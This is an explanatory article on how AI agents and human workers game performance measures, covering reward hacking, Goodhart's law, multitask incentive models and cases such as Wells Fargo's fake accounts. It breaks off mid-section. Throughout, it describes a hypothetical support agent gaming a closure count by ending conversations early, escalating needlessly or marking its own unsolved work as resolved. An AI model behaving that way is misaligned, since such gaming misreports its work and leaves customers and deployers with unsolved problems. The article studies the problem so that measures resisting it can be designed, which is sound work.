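# How performance measures are gamed by AI agents, and how composite outcome measures are built to resist it

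## What a performance measure is and how it acts on an agent

A performance measure is a number someone uses to score an agent's behaviour, whether to train the agent, choose between agents or set their pay. An agent here is anything that acts on somebody's behalf, such as a call-centre worker or a program that answers customers' messages. Designers rely on these numbers because they usually cannot observe everything they want. But an agent can often raise the number without bringing about what the designer wanted.

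Suppose a company runs an automated support agent and scores it by conversations closed per hour. The agent can raise its score by solving problems faster, as the company intended. It can also end each conversation after the first reply, send a link to a help page instead of an answer, treat a customer who pauses to look for an order number as having left, or immediately pass anything slow to a human colleague. If the company counts a returning customer as a new conversation, an unsolved problem can score better than a solved one, because the agent can close two conversations instead of one. The agent can do all this without malice or any understanding of what a customer is. These behaviors raise the score just as solving problems faster does, so the company cannot tell from the score alone which of them occurred.

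The company's *true objective* is what it wants from the agent. Roughly, it wants customers to leave with their problems solved, at a bearable cost, and cases that need a human to reach one. No single instrument measures all of that, so the company uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective. Its proxy is the closure count. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do in each situation, such as when to ask another question or end the conversation. *Gaming* means raising the measure in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it. Machine-learning researchers also call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

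T(x, y) is the true value of giving response y in situation x, and P(x, y) is the score that the proxy assigns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), calls a proxy misspecified when it fails to rank responses in the same order as T. A crude proxy can therefore be harmless, as long as better responses always score higher. Closures per hour fails this test. When a customer cannot log in, one reply might walk them through a reset in nine minutes, while another sends a link and closes the conversation in one (the times are illustrative). P ranks the second reply higher, even though the first has the higher true value.

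Wang and colleagues also define a "proxy gap", T(x, y) − P(x, y), and describe reward hacking as training that shifts an agent towards responses with a high P while T falls. Subtracting P from T only makes sense if they share a scale. Closures and solved problems do not, so the ranking test is probably more useful for a support agent. The survey also cites a stricter definition, under which hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective. The definition of gaming above is wider because it includes effort that raises the number and changes nothing else.

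Conversations closed per hour is an *activity measure*, a count of what the agent did. An *outcome measure* records what changed for the person served. The distinction matters in support work because *closure*, the end of a conversation, is easy to confuse with *resolution*, the solving of the customer's problem. A company that checks whether the customer comes back about the same problem within a week is at least trying to measure an outcome. There are still decent reasons to prefer activity measures. A count is available immediately, takes almost no effort to collect, and depends mostly on the agent, whereas an outcome may depend on whether a courier lost the parcel. An outcome measure is also still a proxy, since some customers who never come back have given up on getting their problem solved.

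### Four ways a measure reaches behaviour

A count that appears in a monthly report but affects no decision changes little. A measure acts on an agent when somebody connects it to the agent's behaviour, and there are four common ways to do this.

A performance measure acts on an agent most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and a rule called the reward function gives each result a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the program's internal parameters to make actions that earned more reward more likely. Over many repetitions, the program's behaviour shifts towards whatever the reward function scores highly. For language models, the reward can come from a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, from another AI system's judgement, or from an automatic checker, such as a test that code runs correctly.

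Training works even if the agent does not know the measure, because the algorithm changes the agent's parameters from outside. If brisk conversations earn the reward, a support agent will become brisker even if it has never seen the phrase "conversations per hour".

People can also use a measure to choose between versions of an agent. Suppose the company writes twelve sets of instructions for its agent, runs each for a week on a share of its customers, and keeps the set with the most closures. No version learns anything during the trial, and again the agent can be unaware of the measure. But if one set of instructions happens to make the agent abrupt, that set may well win. The more versions the company tries, the more likely it is that one of them closes conversations quickly for a bad reason. Trying more versions increases *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard a process of training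 or search pushes behaviour towards a higher score.

With a language-model agent, the company can skip both and tell the agent in its instructions to close as many conversations as it can. In this case the agent does need to know the measure, because the instruction works only if the agent sees it and acts on it. The effect starts at once and should stop when the company deletes the instruction, unless training has since reinforced it. How far the agent goes depends on how literally it takes the instruction and what limits the company includes with it.

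The oldest way a measure acts on people is through pay. The Gresham College lecture *The Perverse and the Reverse* describes a financial services organisation that set its helpline staff a number of minutes per customer query and tied their bonuses to it. The staff soon found they could hit the target fairly accurately. Pay only changes behaviour this way if people know the measure, or at least have a fair idea of what earns the bonus. But it usually also leads to some selection. If staff who close queries quickly get promoted and slow ones leave, the team's average behaviour shifts, even among people who never read the bonus scheme.

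*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with an employment contract. To align a worker perfectly with an employer, a contract would have to specify the worker's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists have long held that people cannot routinely write such a contract, because they cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and some of what matters cannot be observed or proved to whoever enforces the contract. Reward designers face close parallels to each of these obstacles. The paper concludes that a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for it as economists plan for incomplete contracts.

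The comparison is limited, as they acknowledge, because a worker has their own interests and needs a reason to put the employer's first, while an artificial agent gets its goal from its designer. In principle, then, the agent's goal and the designer's are the same. In practice, the agent's goal is the reward function as written. Where that function departs from what the designer values, the agent's goal conflicts with the designer's, much as a worker's interests might conflict with an employer's.

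*Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a set of reader's notes on a standard AI textbook, says that a machine's performance measure comes from its designer and that the machine may have no explicit representation of it. Hiding the measure from the agent is therefore no defence against gaming that arises through training or selection. It may help when the measure is a goal in the agent's instructions or part of a bonus scheme, because the agent has to know the measure to aim at it. Knowing the measure can still make gaming through training or selection worse. Wang and colleagues argue that large models can reason about how others evaluate them, which would let an agent search deliberately for weaknesses in its measure that a simpler agent could only find by chance.

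These routes can also act on the same agent together. A developer may train a support agent on one measure, its instructions may mention another, and the manager who chose it may have a bonus that depends on a third.

### Where the idea comes from

Several writers in different fields described the problem in the 1970s, with different emphases. It is now known by the name of one of them, Charles Goodhart, a Bank of England economist. The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to a paper he gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes the background. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the definition of money that had shown the steadiest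 relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns tended to occur in the series the banks had targeted. Goodhart remarked that any regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

Goodhart meant it as a joke, by his own account, and based it on limited observation with no deeper theory. The claim is also narrower than people often assume. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that it concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations. These regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Closures per hour might behave in the same way. In a team that isn't scored by closures, the people who close the most conversations may well be those who know the product best, and a manager who studied the records would find a real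 link between closures and good service. That link holds partly because nobody has a reason to close a conversation early, and paying for closures gives them one.

Goodhart also points out that authorities want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may be reluctant to intervene when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the figures. The later slogans leave this out. A support manager who has promised the board a higher closure rate has much the same reason to overlook manipulation.

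Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, reached a similar conclusion in a paper of the mid-1970s. He proposed two "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The second is that this use also makes the indicator more likely to distort the processes it was meant to monitor. Goodhart had described a relationship that stopped holding, whereas Campbell's second law is that the work being measured also gets worse.

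He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but in one of his cases, moving from an activity measure toward an outcome measure changed the form of the gaming without ending it. When an employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, ineffective interviews. When it rated them by the number of people placed in jobs, which is much closer to an outcome, they concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

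In his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr argued that organisations often reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, then complain about the people who respond to the reward. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. In Kerr's cases, the measure may have been wrong from the start, whereas Goodhart's banks chose an indicator that had worked, and it then failed. What a company should do depends on which problem it has, because past data would have shown the flaw in Kerr's cases but made the banks' indicator look reliable.

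The version that most people now quote came two decades later. In *‘Improving ratings’*, an anthropologist's commentary on the audit of British universities, Strathern (1997) wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". As McIntyre (2000) notes, Strathern was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her example was examination results: the more everyone expects an upper second-class degree, the less such a degree distinguishes one student from another. Her claim is stronger than Goodhart's, and it doesn't indicate how heavily people can optimise for a measure before it fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe how a metric can help to improve a system for a while, but fails when people use it so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. They also argue that the term "Goodhart's law" covers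 several distinct failures.

### Scoring the state of the environment

The standard example in AI is a vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a cleaning agent whose designer measures success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent will bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and score well. "You often get what you ask for", they warn. The designer wants to measure how clean the floor is, which Russell and Norvig concede is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

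The support agent can do something similar. If a company counts every closure, the agent gets credit each time it closes the same unsolved problem after the customer returns. In later editions, Russell and Norvig turn the cleaning example into general advice to design the measure around what one wants in the environment, not around how one thinks the agent ought to behave. They also warn against measuring success by the agent's own opinion of it, since an agent could score perfectly by deceiving itself. For a support agent, that rules out letting it mark its own conversations as resolved and counting the marks. The company would do better to check some days later whether the refund arrived or whether the customer can log in.

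Following this advice removes the reward for bringing in dirt, which is the main reason to prefer outcome measures to activity measures. It takes more work, because somebody has to inspect the floor. An outcome measure also covers only the part of the environment that the designer thought to inspect, so a vacuum cleaner scored on the floor alone loses no points for knocking over a vase if it sweeps up the pieces.

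## How a measure that leaves things out redirects effort

A hypothetical example shows how far a closure count can differ from what a company wants. Suppose 100 customers write to a company whose support agent could solve 70 of their problems. The other 30 need a human, perhaps because they involve refunds the agent can't authorize.

The company can choose between three policies. The fast closer spends two minutes on each conversation, closes all 100 and resolves 40 of them. The careful agent spends four minutes on each, resolves 65, escalates 30 and closes 5 without resolving them. Of its 30 escalations, 28 needed a human, and the agent could have resolved the other two itself. The over-escalator spends one minute on each conversation, resolves the 10 easiest and hands the other 90 to a human.

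If an escalation doesn't count as a closure, the fast closer makes 100 closures in 200 minutes, or 30 an hour. The careful agent makes 70 in 400 minutes, or 10.5 an hour, and the over-escalator makes 10 in 100 minutes, or 6 an hour.

We can now put a price on what happens to the customers. Handling a conversation costs $0.50. Escalating it to a human, who solves the problem, costs $6 for the human's time. Closing it without solving the problem costs $20 in repeat contacts, compensation and lost customers.

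| Policy (illustrative figures) | Resolved | Escalated | Closed unresolved | Closures per hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast closer | 40 | 0 | 60 | 30 | $1,250 |
| Careful agent | 65 | 30 | 5 | 10.5 | $330 |
| Over-escalator | 10 | 90 | 0 | 6 | $590 |

The fast closer has by far the best score but costs almost four times as much as the careful agent. Nearly all of its cost comes from the 60 customers it sent away with their problems unsolved.

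The $20 assigned to an unresolved closure is the least certain of these prices, and changing it can change which policy is cheapest. The fast closer is the cheapest policy only if an unresolved closure costs less than about $3.27, and it is the most expensive above $9. Above $72, the over-escalator becomes cheaper than the careful agent, because five unsolved problems then cost more than 60 extra escalations. A company that supports medical equipment might reasonably want its agent to escalate almost everything.

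### Effort moves to the task that earns the reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task. In those models, stronger incentives produce more work, and their main drawback is risk, because the worker's income depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, so incentive pay also affects how the worker divides attention between them.

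Suppose a support worker has two tasks, ending conversations quickly and diagnosing the customer's problem, and the company can measure only the first. It pays a fixed sum plus a commission for speed. The worker puts more effort into speed until the extra commission no longer makes up for the extra effort. If both tasks draw on the same limited attention, the effort spent on speed makes diagnosis more tiring, so the worker does less of it.

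The best commission allows for this loss. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

best commission = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ is the value to the company of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of one more unit on the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much an extra unit of effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured effort that one more unit of measured effort displaces.

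Suppose a unit of speed is worth $4 to the company, a unit of diagnosis is worth $10, and each unit of speed displaces 0.3 units of diagnosis. The best commission is then $1 per unit of speed. If each unit displaces 0.4 units of diagnosis, the best commission is zero, and if it displaces 0.5, the company should charge the worker for speed. If the tasks instead help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the best commission is higher than $4.

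Even if the worker is indifferent to risk, a fixed wage can be the best contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder who is remodelling a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The builder's cost depends only on total effort, so an hour on one activity is as tiring as an hour on another.
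- The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work without any incentive.
- The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the unmeasured part gets no attention.

A builder on a fixed wage works the hours they are willing to work anyway and doesn't mind how they divide them between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible balance. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care. The builder then puts all their effort into speed, and the job loses its value.

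The result is extreme because it rests on strong assumptions. In practice, most people paid a small bonus for one task don't abandon the others. But even under weaker assumptions, the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that fits this general point. Anderson and Schmittlein had found that electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees pay at most 10% of their sales in royalties, whereas the managers of otherwise very similar company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. This evidence is correlational, and other explanations are possible.

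Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer who wants to keep strong incentives can benefit from splitting the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and has strong incentives, while another does the rest. A support company could pay per closed conversation for password resets and pay a fixed wage for billing disputes, if it can sort the conversations before anyone answers them. An employer can also be vague about what it will reward. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier when the employer does not. If the worker can't tell which task will earn more, concentrating on the easy one is risky. This reduces gaming among workers who dislike risk, but it also exposes them to more risk.

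### Whether the argument carries over to artificial agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with employment contracts and argue that artificial agents have the same problem with multiple tasks as employees do. A designer often thinks of a job as one task when it is several. An agent sent to fetch coffee, for example, should also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. Some parts of a job are also easier to reward than others. The designer of a self-driving car can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will find it much harder to reward it for accommodating other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that the designer may need to reward speed less than is technically possible, and may sometimes do best to leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward.

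A fixed wage has no exact equivalent in training, though. The builder does decent work for a fixed wage because they are willing to work anyway. If a support agent gets the same reward for every conversation, the learning algorithm has no basis for making any action more likely than another, and the agent learns nothing useful. This may be acceptable for a language model that already answers customers reasonably well. Rewarding closures for only a short period of training is probably the closest equivalent to a weak incentive.

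Human workers also behave better than their contracts require. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could cost them money, damage their reputation or make them feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Lawyers call unwritten obligations like the worker's *implied terms*. Courts and social norms supply them, so a contract can leave a great deal out and still work.

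A helpline worker on a closure bonus may still stay on the line with a distressed customer, because any decent colleague would. An AI agent rewarded for fast closures has no term in its reward for doing so. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that artificial agents will need some way to consult a community's norms when their reward leaves a gap. They don't recommend writing those norms into the agent, which they think is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

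### What distortion costs

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) uses a multitask model to characterise performance measures by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the score and the actions that create value. Risk comes from things the agent can't control. A simple version of such a model, without the risk, can be used to calculate exactly how much a company loses by using a measure that weights the wrong things.

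An agent chooses how much effort to put into two activities, a = (a₁, a₂). For example, a₁ could be effort spent on ending conversations quickly and a₂ effort spent on finding out what is wrong. Effort costs the agent ½|a|², where |a|² = a₁² + a₂², so each extra unit costs more than the last. The company gets f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ in value. It can't observe this value, so it pays the agent b for every point on a measure, g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The strength of the incentive is b.

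The agent chooses the effort a that maximizes b(g·a) − ½|a|², which is a = bg. It therefore divides its effort in proportion to the measure's weights, g, whatever the true weights, f, are. Changing b changes the total amount of effort but not how the agent divides it.

The surplus is the value to the company minus the cost of the effort. Putting a = bg into this gives

S(b) = b(f·g) − ½b²|g|².

This is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|², where S = (f·g)²/(2|g|²). If the company could choose the effort directly, it would set a = f and get a surplus of ½|f|², known as the first best. Dividing one by the other gives the share of the first best that the measure can achieve:

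(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ,

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the measure has the right proportions, the angle is zero and nothing is lost. If it is at right angles to the value, the best incentive is none at all.

Suppose that finding out what is wrong is worth three times as much as speed, but the measure gives speed three times the weight of finding out what is wrong. With speed listed first, the true values are f = (1, 3) and the measure's weights are g = (3, 1).

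| Incentive strength b | Effort (speed, diagnosis) | Value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best (effort chosen directly) | (1, 3) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 (the best available) | (1.8, 0.6) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | (3.6, 1.2) | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| 2 | (6, 2) | 12 | 20 | −8 |

The cosine of the angle is 0.6, so this measure can achieve at most 36% of the first-best surplus, or 1.8 out of 5. Doubling the incentive from its best level eliminates the surplus, and a strength of 2 leaves the company and the agent together 8 worse off than if the agent had done nothing. Value still rises as the incentive gets stronger. At a strength of 2 it is higher than in the first best, so a manager who looked only at output would think the scheme was working. The loss comes from the agent's effort, which the company eventually has to pay for.

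The fast closer is worse than this case, because closing conversations early directly destroys value. In the model, the angle between f and g would have to be more than 90 degrees, making f·g negative. Any positive incentive would then do harm, even if effort were no burden to the agent.

The two activities could also be serving two kinds of customer. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that making different choices in different situations is mathematically the same as dividing effort between tasks. A closure count counts a password reset the same as a disputed bill, so it can shift effort towards customers with easy problems even if the agent handles each conversation honestly.

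This model covers a single period, and its conclusion that incentives should be weakened doesn't always hold over several periods. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, add career concerns and ratchet effects, in which good results now lead to harder targets later. They find that more distortion in the measure can then make a stronger monetary incentive optimal.

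### What happens to the things left out

In Baker's setting, the agent's dislike of effort limits how hard it pursues the measure. An artificial agent may have no such limit. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens to the things a proxy leaves out if an agent optimises the proxy as far as possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world by L attributes that a human cares about, each with a lower bound. The human's utility rises with each attribute, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The agent's proxy depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state.

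To prove this, suppose the agent has settled on a state in which some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. Its score would then go up, so the state can't have been final. This holds even if the human cares most about the omitted attribute, because the proxy doesn't include it.

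A support agent scored by the number of tickets it closes per hour has limited time. Checking that a password reset worked takes perhaps thirty seconds and adds nothing to the score. An agent that fully optimises its score will skip these checks, along with anything else that takes time and doesn't lead to a closed ticket.

An attribute can reach its minimum without causing a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four are at 5. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The agent then raises those two to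 about 7.1 each and lets the others fall to zero. Utility drops to about 14.1, a loss of about 30% that many companies would accept.

Their second theorem gives stronger conditions under which losses become unlimited. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, must be either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each attribute matters less, or takes more resources to increase, the more of it there is. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low. Then, for any level of utility, however bad, full optimisation leaves the human at or below that level if the omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough.

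These theorems don't cover every case. If lowering an omitted attribute frees nothing that could raise the proxy, the agent has no reason to lower it. For example, if a program can write a polite reply as quickly as a rude one, a closure target gives it no reason to be rude. The theorems also assume that the agent optimises the proxy fully, so an agent that stops early may do no harm, or even some good. A later section covers how the gap grows with optimisation.

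Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to change the set-up so that the human gains. The first is to make the agent keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that a suitable proxy can only go up when the human's utility does. They concede that this is hard to arrange, since the designer would have to protect a large number of attributes without knowing all of them. The second is to keep replacing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that matter most at the time. That works if the agent changes the world slowly compared with how often the human intervenes, and doesn't waste resources along the way. For a support company, this would mean reviewing the measure often enough to catch a decline in whatever it currently leaves out.

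Including every attribute wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy could respond to everything the human cares about and still be too simple. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which even such a proxy can lead to catastrophe.

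They also give a simpler example, in which an agent controls two railway switches and so can leave the junction in four possible states. The agent values three of the states exactly as its designers do, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which the trains crash. Strong optimisation therefore leads it to the crash, even though it agrees with its designers about three quarters of the states. The example shows that a harmful proxy can pass a test of average agreement, but not how likely training is to produce one.

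### Testing whether a measure can be hacked

It would be useful to know in advance whether a measure is safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict test. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

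J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two reward functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. A pair that is tied under either function doesn't count.

For the support agent, let J₁ be closures per hour and J₂ be minus the total cost. Going from the careful agent to the fast closer raises J₁ from 10.5 to 30 but lowers J₂ from −330 to −1,250, so the pair (J₁, J₂) is hackable. Going from the over-escalator to the fast closer also raises J₁ and lowers J₂. Closures per hour correctly ranks the careful agent above the over-escalator, so only the two comparisons involving the fast closer are wrong. If the company could rule out the fast closer, closures per hour would be unhackable relative to the two remaining policies.

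Leaving things out doesn't always make a reward hackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Their rule of thumb is that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail included.

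For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is always a useful simplification of this kind, meaning an unhackable reward that isn't constant and doesn't just reproduce the true ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that this no longer holds once the set includes every policy that acts partly at random. Two reward functions are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them is constant, and so gives no guidance.

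The support example shows that a score can rank a few policies correctly and still be hackable once policies can act at random. Suppose the company replaces closures per hour with a score that gives the careful agent 10 points for a batch of 100 conversations, the over-escalator 9 and the fast closer 0. This ranks the three policies correctly. A fourth policy picks at random for each batch, acting as the careful agent 80% of the time and as the fast closer 20% of the time. It costs $514 on average, which is less than the over-escalator's $590, but it scores only 8 points against the over-escalator's 9, so the new score is hackable. To avoid this, the company would have to make the gaps between the scores proportional to the gaps between the costs, which would put the over-escalator at about 7.2 points, but if it knew the costs well enough to do that, it would have little need for a proxy.

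Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A single badly ranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never come across them. The definition also treats a policy with a low score and a high true value the same as one with a high score and a low true value, although the first is usually less of a worry because an agent optimising the score is unlikely to find it. A hackable measure could therefore go wrong, but whether it does depends on which policies the agent finds. In the support example, the agent may well find the fast closer's policy, because it is simple and has the highest score of the three.

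*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that the agent starts from, such as typical human behaviour. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

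If the required correlation held, a company that went from the careful agent to the fast closer would meet this definition, because its costs would have risen from $330 to $1,250. But if its old system had closed all 100 conversations without solving anything, at a cost of $2,050, moving to the fast closer would save it $800 and would not count as reward hacking. The company would still pay $920 more than it would with the careful agent, so it also has to compare its agent with the best policy it could have had.

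## How people have gamed the measures they are paid by

A support worker paid a bonus for closed conversations can raise the count without helping customers any more. They could log conversations that never took place (fabrication), hold an awkward case open until the next bonus period (timing), take the password resets and leave the billing disputes to colleagues (case selection), or file an unsolved complaint under a heading that the scheme counts as closed (relabelling). Economists and regulators have found versions of all four in banks, schools, job-training centres and hospitals, and in some of these places they measured how much the gaming changed the numbers.

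The harm from gaming varies a good deal. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) classifies responses to a measure using a model in which a worker divides effort between activities. For each activity, m is how much a unit of effort raises the measure, v is how much it raises true value, and c is how burdensome the effort is.

| Response | Conditions | What the employer can do |
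|---|---|---|
| Accounting manipulation | m > 0, v = 0, c = 0 | Discount the score |
| Gaming, in a narrow sense | m > 0, v ≤ 0, c ≥ 0, and either v < 0 or c > 0 | Eliminate it |
| Marginal misallocation | v > 0, c > 0, but m differs from v | Add finer measures or human judgement |

Most people would also count accounting manipulation as gaming. An employer that doesn't know how much the manipulation added to each score will reward the people who manipulate most and misread its own figures. The manipulation would be harmless if the employer knew that amount and could subtract it.

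### Inventing the result

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, wanted to lead its industry in "cross-selling", or selling more products to existing customers. It set sales goals for its staff and paid bonuses for meeting them. For some bonuses, a new account counted only if it held money soon after opening, presumably to make sure that the customer intended to use it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2016) that employees got round this condition by opening accounts without customers' knowledge, then moving money in from the customers' real accounts for long enough to earn the credit. The regulator calls this "simulated funding". Employees also applied for credit cards in customers' names and enrolled people in online banking with email addresses that were not the customers' own.

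The bank's own analysis, covering May 2011 to July 2015, identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. About 99,000 of these accounts and cards incurred fees, totalling roughly $2.4 million. Staff may therefore have added two million sales to the count while bringing in an average of little more than a dollar in fees for each. The total is uncertain because the analysis counted possible cases. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings, but it dismissed roughly 5,300 employees for these practices.

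In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), which supervises national banks, charged five of the bank's former senior executives and announced settlements with others, including the former chief executive. Its complaint, quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo regulator punishes leaders who created culture of fear*, alleged that the bank was better equipped to detect employees who missed their sales goals than employees who cheated. Representatives of four of the executives said that the four had acted with integrity. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC concluded in its final decisions of January 2025 that thousands of employees had engaged in misconduct under pressure to meet unreasonable goals.

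Customers can say whether they asked for an account, but it is harder to tell whether a class learned what its exam results suggest. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had tampered with their pupils' tests.

Until 1996, Chicago mainly used the tests to tell teachers and parents how a child was doing. From that year, the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. A school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. The district also began to hold back pupils in certain grades who scored below a minimum in reading or mathematics.

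Jacob and Levitt had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, and they looked for two signs of cheating. The first was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a poor result the next year, since altering an answer sheet teaches a child nothing. They ranked each class's average gain against other classes on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated

score fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

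A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 5th the next gets about 1.8 out of a possible 2, while a class at the median in both years gets 0.5. The second sign Jacob and Levitt looked for was an odd pattern of answers, such as blocks of identical answers to consecutive questions, or pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right.

Suspicious answers and large score fluctuations can each occur by chance, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with large score fluctuations rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship from the middle of the distribution to estimate how many classes would show both signs without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. They concluded that cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

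The method often misses cheating. In simulations where a teacher corrected six answers for half the class, it caught the teacher less than 60% of the time. Its false positive rate was only 2% for a good teacher who achieved a similar improvement honestly.

Their best evidence comes from spring 2002, when the district let them retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the original exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives the average gain in reading since the previous year.

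| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers, but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain, ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| All Chicago classrooms | 14.3 | not retested |

Jacob and Levitt chose the groups before the retest, so they could not have fitted them to the results. The second row suggests that some teachers cheated to make poor teaching look average. An auditor who checked only the best scores would have missed these teachers.

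Cheating also depended on incentives. In classrooms one standard deviation below average, the two new policies raised the probability of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.1%. Cheating did not increase in classrooms with average or better pupils. It was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classrooms, where a teacher had to handle two tests with different correct answers.

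### Choosing when to measure

People can game a measure without filing false reports. In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government funded local job-training agencies under the Job Training Partnership Act, and agencies that met performance standards typically received extra money. One of the main measures was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the agency formally ended their enrolment. The agency could choose any day within 90 days of the end of training.

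An agency could end a trainee's enrolment as soon as training finished if the trainee had a job, or wait until they found one. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether agencies did this and whether it did harm. Heckman and colleagues report that the timing raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%. About a quarter of the trainees who had a job on the day their enrolment ended no longer held that job three months later.

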